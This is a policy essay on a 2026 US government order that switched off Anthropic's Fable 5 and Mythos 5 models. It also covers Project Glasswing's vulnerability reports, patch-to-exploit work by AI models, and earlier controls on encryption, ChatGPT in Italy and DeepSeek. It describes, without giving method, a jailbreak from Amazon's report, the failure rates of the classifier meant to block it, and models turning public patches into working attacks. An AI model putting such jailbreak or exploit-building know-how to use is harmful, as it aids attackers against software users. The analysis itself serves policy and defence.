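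Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings and write the reports. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% real. Anthropic says it and these firms have confirmed many more bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report. To save time, Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

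In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the flaws maintainers had finished patching, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then. Many of the others were not yet late, because the software industry normally gives a maintainer 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November the 90 days had passed for every flaw Anthropic reported before August.

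Companies can repair their own code much faster because they don't have to persuade someone outside the company to read a report. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it will gradually move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed. This seems the right priority for open-source software, since finding more flaws does little good while earlier ones are still waiting to be fixed.

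### What outside counts add

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most critical independent count. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, about 0.5% of all those published this year. It also reported that Anthropic's ledger of disclosed flaws listed only 217 as fixed, up 15 from September.

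KIberblick compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that both 217 and 629 are correct. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which a maintainer has since released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gave the dashboard's September total as 421. By that measure, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months, which is slow but far more than 15.

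VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The increase is evidence of poor bookkeeping at Anthropic, but VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Garrity has better evidence for that concern in 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

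The critics have a stronger case about the quality of the reports. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers called 51.3% serious. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have handled reports of minor and moderate flaws in public because so many are arriving from all sources. Each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

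In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The complaint about patching was fair for open-source software, and largely still is, but it does not apply to Firefox. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal because the details would help attackers, but it forces outsiders to take Anthropic's largest numbers on trust.

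VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, but this does not show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck concluded. The head start was meant to let defenders patch flaws before anyone attacked them, and flaws patched in time never appear in a list of exploited flaws. The figure does not show that Glasswing prevented attacks either, because most known flaws are never exploited. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed with similar flaws they left unpatched.

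### Patches that help attackers

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. The months of repair work therefore produced thousands of clues for attackers. Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could use such clues. The model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

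By October the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this too, for about $1,000 per Firefox release. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that their whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, mostly for setup and testing, and that they spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. Chrome and Firefox now ship weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that even this is fast enough.

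The benefit of a head start depends heavily on what happens after an engineer writes the fix. A browser maker can keep the fix private until the update is ready, and most users then receive it automatically. A hospital that tests every update for a month gets much less protection from the same patch. If attackers can easily use the patch to work out an attack, the hospital may be worse off during that month than if nobody had found the flaw.

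PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, had an emergency of this kind in October. Security researchers had found two critical flaws while auditing it with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers shipped fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers with AI would be faster than the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had set up, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

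Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the episode to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in the system that turns website names into network addresses. Many companies also had to coordinate their fixes then, long before AI could help. Moussouris expects many more such emergencies as people use AI to audit the code that everyone depends on.

The PHP emergency partly supports early access, since defenders found the flaws first. It also shows that once a flaw is known, the race to patch it takes days, and a control placed on one American model in June did not help defenders in that race in October. A control could slow attackers at this stage only if they had no other model that could work out an attack from a patch, and by October they had GLM-5.3.

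### What officials did with the 18 days

An unnamed official said in June that the models should stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government hardened its national security systems. This is the most promising defence of the order because the official gave both a specific task and a rough timescale. To support it, officials would need to show which systems they patched or isolated between 12 and 30 June, and that they would not have done so as quickly if the models had been on sale.

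The accounts of how the order ended do not show that any hardening took place during the delay. Anthropic's post on the return of Fable 5 describes more than two weeks of work with the government, Amazon and others on Amazon's report and the safeguards, but does not mention hardening. Lutnick did not give it as a reason for lifting the order either. Agencies often keep such work secret, and Anthropic might not have known about it, so some hardening may well have taken place. But the plan that one official described at the start is not enough evidence to count hardening in the order's favour.

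The order was also awkward for this purpose, because for the first two weeks an agency that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems would have lost access to Anthropic's service like everyone else.

### Whether the new filter needed a shutdown

The one clear result of the 18 days was an improved classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

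The figure applies to one known technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Even a 1% failure rate can matter if an attacker is able to keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a hundred blocked requests in a row might well get an account banned. More importantly, even a perfect filter on Fable 5 would not have stopped people from getting this help from Kimi K2.7.

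Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it had to switch the models off to build the filter. A classifier is separate from the model, so engineers can train a new one while the old one is running. Anthropic plans to keep updating its classifiers this way now that Fable 5 is back. It could also have sent many more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new filter was ready, which would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable 5 available.

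A defender of the order could answer that Anthropic would not have done the work without the shutdown, even if it could have. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and losing its two newest products gave the company a reason to hurry. This argument is plausible, but Anthropic disputes how serious the finding was, and 90 minutes was hardly enough time to train a classifier. Officials could have set a deadline of a week or two and threatened an export control if Anthropic missed it. The jailbreak unlocked so little that attackers would have gained almost nothing in the meantime.

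The new filter's extra false alarms continued after the order ended. Anthropic did not say how many there are. For example, if a company's programmers send 10,000 harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks another 1% of them, they face 100 more interruptions a day. After a few months, the company might have lost more working time to these interruptions than to the 18-day shutdown, especially since it had had access to Fable 5 for only three days before the order.

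### What the order cost defenders and customers

The order deprived defenders of Mythos 5, which is the critics' strongest complaint, but the loss was smaller than the open letter implied. Mythos 5 was three days old, so few security teams can have come to depend on it, and the order did not name Mythos Preview, the model behind most of Glasswing's results. Any partner that still had Mythos Preview lost only Mythos 5's improvements over it. Open-source maintainers were mainly short of people to write patches, and two weeks with fewer new findings may even have been a relief.

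Other defenders lost more. A team that had planned an urgent check of its own code with Mythos 5 had to postpone it or use a weaker model. The foreign Glasswing partners waited longest and were still waiting when the order ended. Some of them presumably maintain software that Americans use, so shutting them out may also have left Americans less safe.

For two weeks the order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models, including any who might have helped fix the safeguards. If Anthropic had kept its American users online, the order would still have cut off the foreign staff of customers with mixed teams, such as Legion LegalTech.

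Vetting can be much more precise than a nationality rule. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and The Hacker News reported a test of the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 using 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first request for ordinary users, and blocked 46 for teams approved only for defensive work. They blocked none for teams approved to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

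This arrangement also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, so a small company or a lone volunteer has to apply before getting much help. But a defender in Toronto can qualify on the same terms as one in Texas, and nobody has to switch off the model for millions of other people. If officials were worried about who was using Fable 5 for security work, they could have asked for a similar arrangement in June.

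The damage to trust is harder to measure. Foreign customers learned that the US government could remove an American model from their business overnight, without accusing them of anything. Gartner's warning to its clients and Sakana's advertisement, which promised a model free of export-control risk, show that people in the industry took this seriously, but not that customers left. A careful foreign company might keep buying the best American model and pay for a second supplier as a backup, so American developers would keep the customer but lose some of its business.

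### Whether the order drove users to Chinese models

Some critics make a stronger claim, that the order pushed users towards Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai did release GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, when users who had just lost Fable 5 were looking for a replacement. But a company cannot train and test a large model in a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before the order. The order could at most have affected the launch date and the attention the model received.

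While Fable 5 was still offline, Axios reported that Graphistry, which makes software for investigators, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. According to a consultant at GuidePoint Security, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Both defenders and attackers were therefore interested in GLM-5.2, but they may not have switched to it from Fable 5, since a good free model would have attracted them anyway.

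The OpenRouter figures usually quoted for the switch cover far too long a period, because they start in late 2024 and include a rise in Chinese models' share that was well under way before June. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. A bank with a yearly contract and a list of approved suppliers would take much longer to switch.

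To detect an effect of the order, researchers would need weekly figures from before and after 12 June, preferably for foreign business customers, and would have to separate the order's effect from that of the GLM-5.2 launch a day later. They would also need to check whether anyone who switched came back after 1 July. A small lasting effect is quite possible, since the US government cannot withdraw a model that a company runs on its own machines. But for most people who lost Fable 5, carrying on with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never switched off, was easier than moving to a Chinese model.

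## What earlier controls on software and online services achieved

Critics of the June order often cite the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Supporters can argue that the same controls delayed its spread for years. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is a closer precedent for switching off an AI service. The 2025 restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek concern a model that anyone could also download.

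### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States treated encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 they could export mass-market programs under easier Commerce Department rules if the keys were at most 40 bits long. The public-key methods that two computers use to agree on a key had a separate limit of 512 bits.

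A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 computer, testing about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes

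2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 per second ≈ 15 days

The same machine would have needed about 2,700 years for every 56-bit key. Some American products for the home market already used 128 bits.

After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded in its report that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government examine and influence products before companies sold them abroad. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read fewer foreign messages. The eventual spread of encryption therefore does not by itself show that the policy failed.

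Critics have good evidence that American export controls on encryption did not contain the technology. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him but dropped the case in 1996. The rules let people export a program printed in a book but not the same program on a disk, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned PGP's code from printed pages. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The security company Sophos (2015) calls the controls "a silly idea from the start", because American companies imported encryption software from countries without such limits.

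The committee still thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Most people use whatever encryption comes with the programs they already have, and more than half of the world's spending on information technology went to American products. A government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. A business in Paris could download PGP, but would have had to install it separately, support it without help and persuade its customers to do the same. Some foreign products were badly designed. One British program accepted a one-character key, although the committee doubted that comparable American products were any better.

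The controls on encryption did little against the most important targets. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and companies had legal ways around the rules. For example, an American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added it.

It is also hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls. The committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them. By Mozilla's count, Firefox users did not load half of their web pages over encrypted connections until early 2017, long after the limits had ended. The controls probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary exported products for most of the 1990s, but lack of interest may have done more than the controls to keep messages readable. Only people with access to classified records could say what the intelligence agencies gained.

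### What the encryption controls cost and left behind

Export controls on encryption also left Americans with weaker products. Netscape offered a download of its web browser with weak encryption, because foreigners could reach the download page. It sold a stronger version in a box, but most Americans chose the download. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4.0 operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often would not. The main expense of a second version was marketing and supporting it, so many companies made only the weak one.

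The government exempted some trusted users. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign offices under American control could usually get a licence for strong products. But such exemptions leave gaps. The committee heard that intruders broke into a multinational company's support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the office did not easily qualify because it belonged to a Chinese company.

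President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, and companies that promised to give officials a way to recover keys could then export products with 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Any fixed limit would have become obsolete as computers improved, and in January 2000 Commerce dropped most limits on key length for ordinary products.

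The best-known lawsuit against the controls ended less decisively than its reputation suggests. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The department told him he needed a licence for the program, for instructions in English and even for his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of three Ninth Circuit judges found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review.

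The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but it never did, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). By then the Commerce Department had exempted publicly available source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. A judge dismissed the case in October 2003 after a government lawyer said officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail his case, according to a report on the Information Security News mailing list. The same report quotes another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, which held that the First Amendment protects source code. EFF can therefore still cite the 1990s cases against the June order, but it can't cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling as binding precedent.

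The weakened encryption outlasted the rules by 15 years. When a browser connects to a website, the two negotiate which encryption to use, and many developers had never removed the old export-grade options. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these options. Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) explains that a Logjam attacker sits between the browser and the website and tampers with the negotiation so that both fall back on a 512-bit key exchange, which the attacker can then break.

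An attacker has to do the slowest part of the calculation only once for each prime number that websites share. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes doing this for the most common 512-bit prime, which was enough to attack 80% of the web servers that still allowed this export-grade method. Threatpost later quoted Adrian as saying that about 1% of servers still supported it.

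Software companies share the blame, since they could have deleted the old options at any time after 2000, but they had added those options to satisfy the export rules. Nobody knows how many people attackers harmed this way, so the number of exposed servers should not be taken as the number of victims.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an order against ChatGPT requiring OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* traces the order to a report of a data breach that had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI itself then withdrew the service from Italy.

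Twelve days later, the authority set conditions for restoring ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gives a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, ask Italian users their age, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", rather than a contract, as its legal basis for training on users' data. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data. It had until 15 May to start a public information campaign and until 30 September to introduce a proper age check.

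ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published more information about how it used data, some of it for people outside Europe as well, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). It also let European users keep their conversations out of training and asked Italians to confirm their age. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that it was still unresolved whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the personal data it had already used for training.

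The Garante pursued that question and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A court in Rome suspended the decision three months later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it in March 2026. The judge found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but did not clear the company, according to PPC Land (2026). The block therefore brought quick changes to notices and settings, which OpenAI could make in a few weeks, but no lasting result on the harder question of training data.

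### What the block did to programmers

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the block, users who listed an employer or other organisation became less likely to publish a release, meaning a finished version of a program that others can download. Their chance of doing so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. The fall had disappeared by the third working day, and their total activity did not measurably change. People sometimes claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output, but the figure applies only to this group's releases.

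The two economists replaced that paper with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. Their basic calculation was

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The analysis also adjusts for lasting differences between users and for trends in each group.

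They found no significant average effect on output. The chance that an Italian user produced something on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 23%, with a margin of error from roughly −0.9 to +2.1, so a large fall is unlikely. However, Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by nearly a third, from a base of only 1.4%.

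Newer users seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something rose by about 2 percentage points, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot had been distracting beginners or giving them wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. But a separate analysis of official Python packages found that experienced contributors produced less during the block.

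Many Italians looked for a way round the block on ChatGPT. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs, services that can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected based on other EU countries, on a scale where 100 is the peak. Over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entrances to the Tor anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not tell how many people got back into ChatGPT.

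The study is a poor guide to the effect of losing a model in 2026. During the ban, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and ChatGPT was much worse at programming then. A programmer who now hands whole tasks to an AI agent would probably lose more. The study also covers only public code and four working days. But it is a good reason to distrust dramatic estimates based on a single measure from the first days of a ban.

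### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and its free chatbot app became popular around the world within days. Several governments restricted the app, mainly because it sent users' data to China. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in late April after changing its privacy terms. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension. Australia, Taiwan and Texas, among others, barred the app from government use.

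These measures did not cover R1's weights, which anyone could still download, and American companies soon offered the model from their own servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. Microsoft was selling access to R1 at the time. Those policies would make little sense if the concern were what R1 could help people do, but they are consistent if the concern is where the data goes, since a copy on Microsoft's servers does not have to send anything to China.

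There is little evidence of how the restrictions affected use. Any fall in downloads in South Korea would mainly reflect the app's removal from the stores, and there seems to be no study of these restrictions comparable to the one on Italian programmers. The share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter kept growing after the restrictions, but probably few of its customers were civil servants using government laptops. The restrictions may well have kept some official data out of China, which was their purpose, but they could not have kept R1's abilities from anyone who wanted them.

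### Why denial works better for nuclear material

Governments have had more success in denying people nuclear weapons, partly because a design is useless without the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the amount roughly needed for a bomb. To enrich that much, a state needs uranium, thousands of precise machines and a plant that inspectors may find. Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and still needed years to build the machines and enrich the uranium. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test, though political pressure and security guarantees also helped to limit the number. Someone who steals an AI model can copy the file thousands of times, which is impossible with uranium, so chips resemble nuclear material more closely than models do.

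| | Suppliers | Copying | Substitutes | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Many, but American companies dominated ordinary software | Easy | Available, but less convenient | Delay |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One | Users could not copy it | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a VPN | Forcing a change |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | One for the app, many for the model | Easy for the weights | The same model on other servers | Protecting data |
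| Nuclear material | A few states and companies | Impossible | Almost none | Denial |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | One | Users could not copy it | Already available for simple tasks, about 19 weeks away for whole attacks | Officially, denial to foreign military intelligence |

### What carries over to a closed frontier model

A government can control a closed model much more completely than it could control encryption. Nobody could recall PGP once people had copies, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, and no user kept a copy. Users could not have used a VPN to get around the shutdown, because the models were offline everywhere.

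Substitutes for AI models, however, arrive much faster than substitutes for software did in the 1990s. A foreign company that wanted to replace Windows or Netscape had to match a whole product and persuade customers to switch, while a substitute for an AI model only has to do one task. The encryption controls had an effect for years partly because foreign companies were slow to build good alternatives into ordinary software. Moonshot offered a model that matched Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks after about 19 weeks.

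The National Research Council committee concluded that export controls can slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. This is still true, but slowing products served the controls' purpose better then than it would now. American agencies wanted to read the messages of people who mostly gave no thought to encryption, so a weak default setting was often enough. Someone planning a cyberattack is already looking for the best available tool, so inconvenience is less likely to stop them.

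For most civilian goods with military uses, Commerce officials in the 1990s had to consider whether foreigners could already get something equivalent. Encryption software did not get the usual exemption for products already available abroad, which made it easier to restrict programs that foreigners already had. Before issuing another order against a model, officials could apply the usual test to the specific task they are worried about. The June order would have failed that test for the tasks in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7 was already available.

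For a government that wants a developer to fix something, Italy's approach was better than Lutnick's in one respect. The Garante also acted before explaining its conditions, but within two weeks it published a list of required changes with deadlines, so OpenAI knew what to do and outsiders could check much of its compliance. South Korea's approach was milder still, because existing users kept their access while DeepSeek changed its terms. This approach would suit a model that hospitals or banks already depend on, as long as the danger does not come from existing users.

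FREAK and Logjam show the risk of a different kind of order, one that requires developers to build a weaker version of a model for foreigners. Businesses would connect their own software to that version, and some would still be using it long after the government had lifted the restriction. Such an order should therefore set a date for removing the weaker version as well as a date for lifting the restriction.
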